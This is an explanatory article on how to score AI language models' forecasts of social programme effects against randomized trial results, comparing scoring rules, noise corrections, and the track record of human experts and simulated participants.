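# Checking AI policy advice against randomized trials

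## How a policy prediction is checked against a randomized trial

A randomized trial assigns people, villages or schools to a programme by chance and later compares those who got it with those who did not. Governments and charities use such trials to learn whether a training course raises earnings or a cash grant keeps children in school. Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo, co-founders of the research network Abdul Latif Jameel Poverty Action Lab (J-PAL), shared the 2019 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economics with Michael Kremer for this kind of work. J-PAL's researchers alone have run more than 1,100 trials in over 90 countries, according to its *Introduction to randomized evaluations*.

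Those results can now also be used to check AI advice. Officials and ordinary citizens ask AI systems which social programmes work, and a language model (a system trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text) will give a fluent answer whether or not that answer is well supported. If the model predicts the size of a programme's effect, and researchers then measure that effect in a trial, anyone can compare the two numbers. The comparison is difficult because the trial's number is itself an estimate, the model's advice usually involves more than a number, and the common ways of scoring the gap can lead to different conclusions about whether the model did well.

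### Why chance assignment makes a benchmark

Indonesia's Raskin programme gave poor households subsidized rice, but in 2012 eligible households received only about a third of the benefit due to them, partly because of corruption. Researchers wanted to know whether identification cards printed with the programme's rules would get more rice to the right people. They chose which villages got cards by lottery, so a village's chances didn't depend on how well it already ran Raskin. If local officials had decided instead, those who were skimming rice would have had good reason to leave their villages out, and the cards would have gone mostly to places where Raskin already worked. Researchers comparing villages with and without cards would then have credited the cards with a difference that was there from the start, which J-PAL calls the selection problem.

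A programme's effect is the difference between how participants fared and how the same people would have fared without it. Nobody can observe the second outcome. Researchers can estimate it from the participants' own past or from similar people who did not take part, but J-PAL's *Why Randomize?* points out that these methods rest on assumptions that no one can test. When a lottery decides who is offered the programme, researchers can estimate it from the people who were not selected.

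A programme's treatment effect is the average difference it causes in an outcome. Researchers often express the effect in SD units by dividing it by the outcome's standard deviation, a measure of how widely people differ on that outcome. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, an effect of 0.20 SD is 3 points.

A lottery leaves only chance differences between the two groups, and these tend to average out as the groups grow. Because some differences remain, repeated runs of the same trial would give results scattered around the true effect. The standard error is the standard deviation of those results. In a simple trial that assigns half the individuals to each group, a standard error of 0.05 SD requires about 1,600 people, and 0.025 SD requires about 6,400. A result of 0.08 SD with a standard error of 0.05 SD is compatible, at the usual 95% level, with true effects from −0.02 to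 0.18 SD.

That is a wide range for a result used to grade predictions. A trial is still a better standard than most, because its error has a known size and isn't biased in either direction. (The standard error covers only chance variation, and some published results do not hold up when other researchers repeat the study.) Trials also cannot check a good deal of policy advice. J-PAL gives the example of monetary policy, where the sample is one country and there is nothing to compare it with. A model's good record on tutoring programmes is therefore not evidence that its advice on interest rates is sound.

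### What a recommendation contains

The recommendation "Fund programme A" depends on a predicted effect, some degree of confidence in that prediction, and a view of what A costs compared with the alternatives. It also depends on a judgment about how much the outcome matters relative to other things the money could buy, such as better health instead of higher test scores.

A trial can check the predicted effect. Checking the forecaster's confidence requires comparing many predictions with trial results. A single result outside an 80% interval proves little, since one result in five should fall outside.

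Random assignment helps a trial measure a programme's effects, but it does not verify the cost figures. A research team can still record costs carefully during a trial, and J-PAL lists cost-effectiveness among the questions that a well-designed evaluation can answer. No experiment on the programme can settle how many points on a reading test are worth one fewer case of malaria. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, ranks possible interventions by their forecast effects and notes that the ranking leaves out differences in cost and treats a standard deviation of any outcome as equal to a standard deviation of any other.

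The rest of this section uses an invented example. A model predicts how three school programmes will affect scores on the same test, and three separate trials then measure the effects, each with a standard error of 0.05 SD.

| Programme | Forecast (SD) | Trial result (SD) | Forecast minus result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.08 | +0.12 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.12 | −0.02 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.00 | +0.05 |

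A check against trials tests the forecast behind the advice, and the advice can be better or worse than the forecast. The model predicts a larger effect for A, but the trials found a larger effect for B. If A costs $100 per pupil and B costs $300, the trial results give a gain of 0.08 SD per $100 for A and only 0.04 for B, so "fund A" is sound advice based on a bad forecast. An accurate forecast can also lead to bad advice.

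### Two ways to get a forecast from a model

Vivalt asks each model to predict a study's result from its pre-registration, a public, dated description of the design and planned analysis that researchers file before they know the results. The question specifies the intervention, outcome, sample, period and unit. The model returns a mean and several points of a probability distribution, including the 10th and 90th percentiles, which bound an 80% interval. It works from the pre-registration without web search to guard against leakage, where a model has already seen the result it is supposed to predict and so looks like a much better forecaster than it is.

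The roundabout way is to have the model play the participants. A researcher describes a person to the model, shows it what that person would see in the comparison group, and records the answer. Then the researcher does the same with the treatment material. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025) writes the simulated effect for person i as

effect for i = g(1, xᵢ) − g(0, xᵢ)

where xᵢ is the description of the person, 1 and 0 stand for treatment and no treatment, and g is the model's answer. The average over all the simulated people is the simulated treatment effect. A simulated person can be in both arms at once, which is impossible for a real one, and so the problem of the missing comparison goes away. This is neat, but it buys less than it seems to. A million simulated pupils will pin down the model's effect to several decimal places without bringing it any closer to the effect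 on real pupils.

A simulation can give answers that look human and still get the effect wrong, because the effect is the difference between the trial's two arms. If the simulated scores are 10 points too high in both arms, the errors cancel and the effect is exactly right. If they are 2 points too high in one arm and 2 points too low in the other, each arm looks accurate but the effect is off by 4 points.

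Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, found that models can predict individual answers well and still misjudge treatment effects. They simulated 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment on climate attitudes and behaviour. On individual answers, the models' average error was only 7% larger than that of ordinary regressions fitted to human data. On treatment effects it was about twice as large, roughly 9 points on a 100-point scale against a little over 4. Choosing the prompt that gave the most realistic answers increased the error in the effects in eight cases out of nine. The study used three small and fairly old models, so the size of the errors may not carry over to current ones, but it remains mathematically possible for any model to give realistic answers and wrong effects.

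In *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026), all eight models tested predicted the direction of an effect better when asked directly than when they acted as the participants. The 30 tasks were based on classic social-science experiments, and the simulations often ran over several rounds of interaction. The score was the share of runs with the right direction minus the share with the wrong one, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The best model scored 0.847 when asked directly and 0.453 when simulating.

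Some of that gap may be memory, since these are famous published studies and a direct question makes it easy for a model to recite a finding. Another plausible cause is that training makes a model cooperate regardless of its beliefs. Zheng and colleagues imagine a treatment that raises the share of people who believe cooperation pays from a quarter to three quarters. Humans who cooperate only when they believe it pays will cooperate far more often. A model trained to be nice may have the same beliefs but cooperate every time in both arms, so the simulated effect is zero. Wording also mattered, as one model's simulation score ranged from 0.220 to 0.593 across paraphrases of the instructions that set up the roles.

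Asking a model directly for a prediction can also give a different effect size than running a simulation. In *Automated Social Science* (2024), researchers asked an early model to predict the results of experiments that they also ran on simulated people. Its predictions mostly matched the simulations in sign, but the predicted effects were on average 13.2 times larger. No humans took part, so the comparison does not show which method was closer to the truth. Because the two methods can differ this much, a report should always state how its forecasts were made.

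### What each score measures

Correlation is the most common score and the easiest to over-read. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely forecasts and results follow a straight line. In the three-programme example it is 0.5. It would still be 0.5 if the model had forecast effects ten times as large, or had added 0.30 SD to each of them. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, show how much this can hide. They had a model answer as each of 1,052 Americans, using long interviews and surveys with those same people. Across five experiments the simulated effects correlated with the real ones at 0.92. They were also too large, by a median factor of 4.9. (With five experiments, the 0.92 is itself rather shaky.)

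Ranking pairs of programmes is closer to what a funder does. The scorer takes every pair and counts how often the forecaster put the more effective programme first. Here the model correctly puts A and B above C but gets the order of A and B wrong, so it scores two out of three. Guessing would average half. The count gives every pair equal weight, even though the order of A and B decides where the money goes. It also ignores uncertainty in the trial results. The results for A and B differ by 0.04 SD, and the standard error of that difference is about 0.07, so the trials provide little evidence about which is more effective.

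One group of forecasters can be better than another at predicting the size of treatment effects but not at ranking them. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked academics and non-experts to forecast how 15 treatments would affect effort on a task. The academics as a group were more accurate, except at ranking the treatments.

Absolute error is the size of a miss, regardless of its direction. The misses here are 0.12, 0.02 and 0.05 SD, so the mean absolute error is about 0.063 SD and the median is 0.05 SD. These figures mean almost nothing on their own, because most social programmes have small effects and predicting zero every time would also produce small errors. In this example, predicting zero gives a mean absolute error of about 0.067 SD, barely worse than the model's.

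The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared misses. It is 0.0058 for the model and 0.0069 for always forecasting zero. Squaring gives large misses much more weight, so programme A alone accounts for 83% of the model's total squared error. Whether this weighting is desirable depends on the use. Someone about to spend a national budget on one programme should probably care more about a single huge miss than about several trivial ones.

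The best answer also depends on whether forecasts are scored by squared or absolute error. Suppose a forecaster believes that a programme has a nine in ten chance of doing nothing and a one in ten chance of an effect of 0.50 SD. The mean of that belief, 0.05, is the best answer under squared error, while the median, 0, is the best under absolute error. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, illustrates the problem with three imaginary forecasters of a volatile asset price. One knows the process that generates the price and forecasts its true mean each day. Another always says 0.05, and has a slightly lower absolute error than the first (0.96 against 0.97) but a clearly higher squared error (7.61 against 5.07). Gneiting recommends telling forecasters in advance either how they will be scored or exactly which statistic to report, such as the mean or median. Asking for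 a "best guess" does neither. Vivalt asks for the mean, which is the best answer under MSE.

Percentage errors are an unreliable alternative when effects are near zero. The forecast for A is 2.5 times the result, but the same ratio can't be calculated for C because C's result is zero.

### Three meanings of calibration

Calibration is agreement between a forecaster's predictions and what happens. Researchers use the word for effect sizes, intervals and probabilities, often without saying which they mean.

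For sizes, the usual check is a slope. The scorer fits a straight line that predicts results from forecasts, and in the example this line is

result = 0.02 + 0.4 × forecast

A slope of 1 would mean that when one forecast exceeds another by 0.10 SD, the results differ by 0.10 SD on average. With a slope of 0.4 they differ by only 0.04 SD, so the model exaggerates the differences between programmes. The slope doesn't measure scatter around the line or constant error, so forecasts that are all exactly 0.30 SD too high still have a slope of 1. Exaggeration can be at least partly corrected by using the line to adjust the forecasts. This changes 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05 to 0.10, 0.06 and 0.04, which are more sensible numbers. The line would have to come from other trials, because otherwise the correction would be circular, relying on the results being predicted. The correction doesn't change the order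 of the forecasts, so A still ranks first.

To check intervals, we compute coverage, the share of results that fall inside them. Suppose the model gives each forecast an 80% interval of plus or minus 0.08. The interval for A runs from 0.12 to 0.28 and misses the result of 0.08, while the other two intervals contain their results. Coverage is 67%, below the 80% target. Three results are too few to show that the model is poorly calibrated, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss at least one of three about half the time.

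Intervals also have to allow for noise in the trial. Even someone who knew the true effect would need an interval of about plus or minus 0.064 to capture 80% of results with a standard error of 0.05. Vivalt explicitly instructs the models to make this allowance. Coverage alone doesn't show whether the intervals are useful. A forecaster can reach 80% by giving absurdly wide intervals for four out of five programmes and an absurdly narrow one for the fifth, so the widths matter too.

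For probabilities, calibration means that things a forecaster calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. The usual summary is the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Suppose the model gives trial A a 99% chance of reporting an effect above 0.05 SD, trial B an 80% chance and trial C a 50% chance. A and B report effects above 0.05 SD, and C does not. The squared gaps are 0.0001, 0.04 and 0.25, so the Brier score is 0.097.

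That is a good score. Programme A adds almost nothing to it, even though its forecast was the worst of the three, because the question was only whether the effect would exceed 0.05, and it did. The Brier score also depends on how predictable the events are. If nine out of ten programmes have a positive effect, a forecaster who says "90%" every time scores 0.09 without knowing anything about the individual programmes.

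A model can have one of these properties and lack another. If the model widened its intervals to plus or minus 0.13, all three results would fall inside them, but the slope would still be 0.4. A claim that a model is "well calibrated" is therefore unclear unless it specifies which property is meant.

### Subtracting the noise in the trials

Part of every forecast error is the trial's fault. The result is the true effect plus an accident of the draw. If the forecaster had no knowledge of that accident, then on average

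(forecast − result)² = (forecast − true effect)² + (standard error)²

A scorer can estimate the error against the true effects by subtracting each result's squared standard error from the matching squared forecast error, then averaging. Vivalt makes this correction wherever a standard error is available.

In the example, the squared standard error is 0.0025. The corrected terms are 0.0119 for A, −0.0021 for B and 0 for C, and their average is 0.0033, down from 0.0058 before the correction. The term for B is negative because the forecast missed the trial result by less than the standard error, which is closer than even a forecast of the true effect would typically come. The correction works for averages but is unreliable for any single programme.

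The same deduction lowers the always-zero forecast from 0.0069 to 0.0044. The gap between it and the model is unchanged, but the model's relative advantage grows from 17% to 26%. Both percentages are valid, but if a report gives one without saying which, readers can't tell whether the deduction was applied.

Noise lowers the correlation. In a large set of trials with as much spread and noise as these three, someone who knew every true effect exactly would reach a correlation of only about 0.57, so the model's 0.5 is better than it looks. Noise leaves the slope about right on average, provided the scorer predicts results from forecasts and not forecasts from results.

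The correction fails if the trial results have leaked into the model's training data. A model that has memorized the published results has memorized their sampling errors along with the effects, so its squared errors are zero before the subtraction and negative after it. A clearly negative corrected MSE over many trials would be a reason to suspect leakage.

### The same forecasts, praised and damned

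An advocate of the three-programme model could accurately report that its forecasts had a median error of only 0.05 SD, correlated at 0.5 with the results, ordered two of the three pairs correctly, and beat a no-effect baseline by 26% after correction for noise. A critic could report, just as accurately, that the forecasts overstated the total benefit by 75%, that the top-ranked programme delivered 40% of its forecast benefit, that the mean absolute error was hardly better than that of forecasting zero for every programme, and that following the forecasts would have meant funding the wrong programme. Three trials are too few for any of these results to be good evidence of how well the model predicts.

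Using more trials reduces the role of chance, but the score still depends on choices such as how to pool the results. Vivalt gives each paper equal weight because a single paper can contribute many outcomes. For the same forecasts and trials in the largest sample, always forecasting zero has an MSE of 0.086 under that rule and 0.051 if every question counts equally.

The score should fit the decision and be chosen before the results are in. A charity picking one of several programmes needs the top of the ranking to be right. It could measure how much it lost by following the model. In the example, that loss is 0.04 SD per pupil, the gap between B and A, if costs are equal. A ministry deciding whether a programme is worth its price needs an accurate effect size, so a forecast that is five times too large is useless to it, even if the model's forecasts correlate well with the results. A researcher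 planning a trial also needs an accurate effect size, because an inflated forecast leads to a sample too small to detect the real effect.

Whichever score is used, the model's forecasts should be compared with another set of forecasts for the same trials. Forecasting zero effect every time is a low bar, though some forecasters have surprising trouble beating it. The official who would otherwise make the decision does not believe that every programme does nothing, and may have years of experience and many earlier studies to draw on. A test of whether to consult a model at all should therefore compare it with a knowledgeable person who answers the same question before the results arrive.

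## How well human experts forecast trial results

A large record of people making such forecasts comes from the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers describe a study before anyone knows its results and invite others to predict them. Invitations have covered cash grants to small business owners in Iraq, psychological support for mothers in Nigeria and subsidized rice seed in India. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed all 100 projects that researchers posted there from 2020 to 2024. The projects drew 53,298 forecasts from more than 4,700 people, and 66 of the projects had results to compare them with. (Not every project tested a programme. One asked how often published claims of "no effect" in economics fail a stricter test.)

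On average, the forecasters overestimated treatment effects, but the average forecast was still quite predictive of the actual effect. When forecasts are too large but still rise and fall with the results, scaling them down makes them more accurate, as with the invented school programmes. In the April 2026 revision of the paper, DellaVigna and Vivalt show how to scale forecasts down by a suitable amount and give more weight to people with good records.

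Shrinking a forecast effect greatly increases the number of people a trial needs. A simple trial needs about 800 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20 SD at the usual 5% significance level, and about 3,100 for an effect of 0.10 SD. Researchers who expect 0.20 SD and recruit 800 people have only a 29% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.10 SD, so they will probably conclude that they found no effect.

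### Who forecasts well

Academics were more accurate than non-academics, though DellaVigna and Vivalt called the difference slight in the first version of the paper. Specialists in a study's own field did no better than other forecasters. People who expressed more confidence in their forecasts were less accurate. The platform tracks the same people across many surveys, and Vivalt (2025), announcing the results, attributed this pattern to a set of overconfident forecasters. A ministry that follows whichever of several experts sounds most confident would probably do worse than one that picks among them at random.

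Forecasters who were accurate in one study tended to be accurate in others, so luck alone doesn't explain the best records among the thousands of forecasters. DellaVigna and Vivalt use this consistency to identify a group of "superforecasters". A panel of motivated repeat forecasters, whom the platform pays, also beat the other users. Repeat forecasters in general did not, so practice alone is unlikely to explain the panel's advantage.

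Specialist knowledge may help more with other kinds of forecast. In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues (2023) collected predictions of social trends rather than trial results, and found that scientists were more accurate if they had expertise in the area.

Different experts may also be good at avoiding different mistakes. *Academics are more specific and practitioners more sensitive forecasting interventions* compared 14,076 forecasts by 1,181 people with the results of a megastudy, a single large experiment that tests many interventions at once. The interventions were meant to reduce partisan hostility and strengthen democratic attitudes in the United States. Academics were better at recognising interventions that would not work ("more specific"), and practitioners were better at recognising those that would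 ("more sensitive"). A government about to roll out one programme nationwide should worry about choosing one that does not work, and so lean towards the academics. A research team choosing 20 ideas for a cheap first test might prefer the practitioners.

### One expert or thirty

Otis, in *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds*, considers a policymaker who wants more people to get vaccinated and must choose from a long list of possible interventions. The policymaker needs to know which intervention will do more, but can tolerate some error about how much. Otis used 9,295 forecasts from 863 academic experts on seven large randomized trials from Jordan, Kenya, Sweden and the United States, which tested interventions such as psychotherapy, soft-skills training and information campaigns. Otis presented the work at BITSS's *Forecasting in the Social Sciences Workshop* in 2023, so it does not cover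 experts who have AI help.

Only 65% of individual experts identified the better of two policies, compared with 50% expected from random guessing. Otis then drew random crowds from the same experts and averaged each crowd's forecasts. Crowds of 10 did 18 percentage points better than individuals. Crowds of 30 picked the better policy 86% of the time, and 92% of the time when the trial gave reasonable evidence that the two policies' effects differed (p < 0.10).

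Averaging works because experts miss for different reasons. One remembers a similar programme that went unusually well, another underestimates how many people will drop out, and a third misreads the scale. These personal errors push in different directions and largely cancel. Errors that the whole profession shares, such as faith in a fashionable theory, do not cancel at all. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, treat averaged forecasts as "portfolios" and study the case in which the errors of any two forecasters have the same correlation, ρ. If each forecaster's error has variance σ², the average of k forecasts then has an error variance of

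σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

As the crowd grows, the error variance falls towards ρσ², so it approaches zero only if ρ is zero.

The table shows how far Otis's crowds fell short of the ideal results in the last column. Those results are calculated from the 65% success rate, assuming that experts' errors are independent and normally distributed and that every pair of policies is equally hard to judge.

| Experts averaged | Better policy chosen, Otis | If errors were independent |
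|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 65% |
| 10 | about 83% | 89% |
| 30 | 86% | 98% |

Shared errors probably explain part of the shortfall. Another part comes from near-ties, where chance in the trial can decide which policy counts as better. The first 10 experts provide most of the gain, and the next 20 add only about three points.

An older experiment shows the same pattern for forecasts of size. In DellaVigna and Pope's study, forecasters predicted how hard people would work at a key-pressing task under 15 treatments. The average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and a smaller absolute error than 96% of individual forecasters. According to a review of the paper on the blog Slate Star Codex (*SSC Journal Club*), a single professor missed by 169 points on average, a group of five experts by 114 and a group of twenty by 99. If typical errors shrink according to the formula above,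 a ρ of about 0.31 reproduces these figures almost exactly. At that ρ, even an unlimited number of similar experts would miss by about 94 points.

Otis's success rates may be high for policy choice in general. Evans, Imai and Toussaert (2025), in *Predicting Social Science Results*, are reviewing 104 papers that collected forecasts of research results. They tested six ways of combining forecasts to choose between two policies, including the mean, the median and the share of forecasters who prefer each policy, and report that only some beat random guessing. König-Kersting, Litovsky and colleagues (2026), in *A many-designs study of 516 algorithms*, had 129 research teams submit methods for combining forecasts, and the results cast doubt on whether anyone can tell in advance which method will work best.

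### When experts are wrong together

Evans and colleagues give an example of a forecasting error that averaging would not have fixed. In one experiment, researchers gave "lost" wallets to strangers and recorded how many people tried to return them. Economists predicted a return rate of 69% for wallets with no money, 69% for wallets with about $13 and 66% for wallets with about $94. The actual rates were 39%, 57% and 66%. Although the economists were exactly right about the fullest wallets, they expected adding $94 to an empty wallet to lower the return rate by 3 percentage points, when it raised the rate by 27.

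Experts on politics made a similar joint mistake about a trial in Pakistan. Provincial politicians there recorded phone messages for their constituents, who could answer a question by pressing keys, and some households later got a follow-up call that responded to the feedback. Ahrenshop and colleagues, in *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial*, asked 280 academics, students and research staff, including policy professionals in Pakistan, to forecast what this would do to people's opinions of their representative and of the government. They offered a modest payment for accuracy. The trial found no significant effects. The mean forecasts were often more than five times the measured effects. (That ratio sounds worse than it is, since almost any optimism looks enormous next to an effect near zero.)

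Forecasts of take-up, meaning how many people would use the service, were poor too. The experts expected just over half of households to answer the call, and just over half of those to answer the question. More households picked up than they expected and fewer answered the question, and the guesses were off by about 25 percentage points. These errors are harder to explain by small denominators, and they concern something an official running the programme would need to know.

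Ahrenshop and colleagues then tested whether better information would improve forecasts. They told some participants that there had been a pilot, and later showed participants that the pilot had found no effects. Mentioning the pilot made no detectable difference to forecasts. After seeing its results, participants who claimed no expertise lowered their forecasts as expected, while self-described experts hardly changed theirs. This is a single trial, so 280 people misjudging the programme in the same way is closer to one failure than to 280. Still, the experts' weak response to evidence is one possible reason why field expertise brought no advantage on the prediction platform.

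A study of messages about masks during the Covid pandemic had many more forecasters, but they did little better. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, Dimant, Clemente and colleagues (2022) asked 1,034 academics, practitioners and laypeople to forecast the effects of seven messages on Republicans and Democrats. Academics and practitioners were more accurate than laypeople, but all three groups overestimated the effects. Across 56 effects, the correlation between the average forecast and the result was −0.03. The messages had no clear effects, so there was little to rank, and much of the variation in the results must have been chance. The same forecasters were far better at predicting attitudes and behaviour without any persuasive message, with a correlation of 0.82. The simulated participants in Li and Ji's study were also better at predicting how people would answer than what would change their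 answers.

### Always predicting zero

If experts are often too optimistic, a rule that predicts no effect every time may beat them. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (Bowen, 2022) tested this with data from five earlier studies involving 640 behavioural scientists. Three of the studies concerned nudges, small changes in wording or presentation meant to change what people do. In the table, "error" is the mean squared error, in the squared units of each row, so it can be compared only within a row.

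| What experts forecast | Mean forecast | Mean result | Experts' error | Error of always saying zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra gym visits per week, 53 nudges | 2.5 | about 0.17 | 6.02 | 0.03 |
| Extra flu vaccinations per 100 people, 22 text messages | 4.5 | 2.1 | 64.24 | 4.80 |
| Percentage-point rise in a target behaviour, 126 trials | 4.98 | 1.61 | 54.59 | 7.48 |

The zero rule was much more accurate than the forecasters each time. Practitioners expected the average gym nudge to produce two and a half extra visits a week, but it produced about one every six weeks. Experience with nudge trials seemed to help a little. The most experienced forecasters in the third study overestimated effects by 2.2 points, 1.4 points less than the novices did, although that difference could be due to chance.

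These are the errors of individual experts. Averaging a panel's forecasts would remove the disagreement between experts but not their mean overestimate, so the panel's mean squared error can't fall below the square of that overestimate. Based on Bowen's figures, this minimum is roughly 5.4 for the gym nudges, 5.8 for the vaccination messages and 11.4 for the 126 trials. All three are above the zero rule's error. The margins for the vaccination messages and the 126 trials are small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates, but for the gym nudges a panel of any size would have done much worse than the zero rule.

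Bowen's fourth comparison used DellaVigna and Pope's key-pressing experiment. The economists had seen how hard people worked for no pay and for 1 cent or 10 cents per 100 points. Bowen drew straight lines between those three results and used them to predict the rest, assuming that people respond only to expected pay, which ignores most of what behavioural economics studies. The rule did at least as well as the economists, with no statistically significant difference. In the fifth comparison, psychologists forecast whether published findings would replicate, and they did worse than a rule that assigned every study a 50% chance.

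Bowen suggests that these forecasts may have been unusually difficult, because researchers tend to run experiments on questions without obvious answers. The zero rule also gives every policy the same forecast, so it can't be used to choose between them, while Otis's crowds chose correctly most of the time. Experts as a group seem to know more about which programme will work better than about how well it will work. That is enough for choosing from a list of candidates, but anyone weighing a programme's benefits against its cost should first shrink the experts' forecasts heavily.

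### Which human a model has to beat

Whether a model is "better than human experts" therefore depends on how many experts' forecasts are averaged. A model that ranked 75% of Otis's pairs correctly would beat the typical academic but lose to the average forecast of ten academics. In the key-pressing experiment, a model with an average error of 120 points would be far more accurate than a single professor but mediocre compared with the average forecast of five.

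Trained or proven forecasters are a separate comparison group for the model. In *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016), crowds of elite forecasters beat crowds of less accomplished ones that were three times as large. To compare the model with such forecasters fairly, researchers must select them by their accuracy on earlier studies and score them on later ones. If researchers instead pick the top scorers on the test itself, they reward luck and hold the model to an unfairly high standard.

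Whether to compare a model with one expert or a panel depends on whom the model would replace. An official with a deadline may have only one adviser to call, so a model that forecasts better than one adviser is useful to that official. A foundation planning a large programme could collect forecasts from a panel, and surveys on the Social Science Prediction Platform typically attract about 50 responses. Asking a single model the same question 50 times can't replace such a panel if its answers all contain the same mistake, which is the case where ρ is close to 1 in the formula for averages.

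Humans and models should also forecast the same trials. Errors from different sets of trials aren't comparable, because it is easier to get close to the result when effects are small and samples are large. Vivalt compares AI forecasts with simple benchmarks such as always predicting zero, which Bowen's experts failed to beat. But those experts forecast different studies, several of them about nudges with tiny effects, so the comparison doesn't show that the models are better than experts.

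Survey design can also affect forecasts. DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020), in *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, collected forecasts for three planned studies and randomly varied the survey form. Most changes made little difference, but people gave higher forecasts when the answer slider covered a wider range. A human panel's forecasts may therefore look more optimistic than a model's if the panel uses a wide slider and the model just returns a number.

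Researchers who adjust a model's forecasts using past results should adjust the human forecasts too. Otherwise, they would credit the model for a correction that also works on human forecasts. For example, the gym-nudge forecasts from Bowen's practitioners would have been right on average if divided by 15. Nobody could have known that exact figure beforehand, but earlier trials could have provided a rough estimate.

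## AI predictions of completed experiments

The quickest way to test a model's forecasts is to use experiments that researchers have already completed, because the results are known. In July 2026, *Nature* published a prominent test of this kind, *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, by Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues. They assembled 70 pre-registered survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 treatment effects. Their main model was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and which is several generations behind today's models. Its age helped the test because its training data ended before many of the experiments became public.

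### Seventy survey experiments

In a survey experiment, researchers show randomly chosen participants a message, such as an argument about vaccines or climate policy, and then ask everyone the same questions. Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate the participants. They gave it a description of an imaginary American, the material shown to one arm of the experiment, and the survey question, and asked how that person would respond. They repeated this for many imaginary people in each arm, so that the simulated sample resembled the country. The predicted effect was the difference between the arms' average answers.

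The predicted effects correlated strongly with the measured ones. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reported a correlation of 0.85 across 476 effects from 105,165 participants. In the later *Nature* version, GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, a much harder standard to meet than a single person's forecast. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also did well. This makes the work easier to check later, because a company can change or retire a model like GPT-4 without notice.

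GPT-4 also systematically overestimated the effects, by a factor of about two according to a commentary by Steve Bickley of the Queensland University of Technology. Halving every forecast would correct much of this error, but another set of experiments could need a quite different divisor. Park and colleagues' interview-based simulations, for example, overestimated effects by much more.

One cause of such errors is that simulated people are too alike. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites several comparisons in which models' answers varied less than people's. Suppose a message moves both real and simulated people by 0.2 points, but the standard deviation (SD) is 1.5 points for real people and 0.75 for simulated ones. The effect is 0.13 SD for real people and 0.27 SD for simulated ones, so the forecast is right in points but twice too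 large in SDs. Dividing the simulated effect by the human SD avoids this problem, but doesn't help if the model also overestimates how far the message moves people.

Ashokkumar and colleagues then tested predictions on a second archive of 15 megastudies with 606 effects. The correlations were lower than for the survey experiments, but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasters. Bickley notes that combining GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone, presumably because their errors partly differ. A research team with both kinds of forecast therefore has good reason to average them, even if one is more accurate.

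An important limit of the main archive for policy is that survey experiments mostly measure what people say just after reading something. Li and Ji found that models' errors were largest for behaviour. In their climate experiment, the correlation between people's beliefs and actions was only 0.11. It was 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulated data, and 0.75 when the prompt told the model to reason from values to beliefs to behaviour. The model seems to have partly inferred what people would do from what they would think, which is risky because many people agree with a message and then do nothing.

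Li and Ji also rewrote three of the messages to argue against the original position. The predicted effects on beliefs and policy support generally fell, as they should, but the predicted effects on action moved in no consistent direction. Removing all the persuasive content from a message about scientific consensus raised the predicted effect on action by about 3.5 points on a 100-point scale.

Some critics of simulated participants accept that models can predict well. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, doubts that answers from imaginary people can measure public opinion, but calls language models excellent at prediction. Bickley warns against treating a good forecast as a sign that the model understands behaviour. An official who only wants to know which of several leaflets will work does not need that understanding. It matters more when the programme is unlike anything in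 the test, because the model's past accuracy is then a poor guide.

### Forecasting an experiment about anger

Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, asked models directly for effect sizes instead of having them play participants. The experiment was unusually complicated, with 27 designs created by teams of researchers. In these, 7,665 people from 23 countries saw a man or a woman react to a workplace incident with or without anger. Participants then rated that person's competence, warmth, dominance, assertiveness and status, and how "out of control" the person seemed. Separating the six ratings by the gender of the person rated and of the participant gave 24 effects of anger.

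The average of 50 GPT-4 answers had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the average forecast of 119 researchers and 0.07 for the average answer of the older GPT-3.5. The mean squared error of the averaged forecasts was 0.03 for GPT-4 and 0.02 for the researchers.

Averaging cut the researchers' mean squared error by about 90%, from 0.22 to 0.02, and GPT-4's by about 70%, from 0.11 to 0.03. The typical researcher and the typical GPT-4 answer were equally accurate, with a median squared error of 0.09, but some researchers made very large errors that GPT-4 avoided, and averaging largely removed these. GPT-4's answers also contained some random error, so asking it 50 times and averaging the answers helped, but a larger share of its error remained.

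Lippert and colleagues also tested whether a chatbot helps people forecast. They recruited 226 people in Auckland, mostly students, and later excluded three from the analysis. Participants first had 25 minutes to predict the same 24 effects without help. They then had another 25 minutes to revise their forecasts, 116 of them with a GPT-4 chatbot and the other 107 with web search but no AI. The median squared error fell from 0.27 to 0.23 with the chatbot, a statistically significant improvement, and from 0.30 to 0.28 with web search, which could easily be chance. The difference between the two improvements was not significant, so the experiment doesn't show that a chatbot helps more than a search engine.

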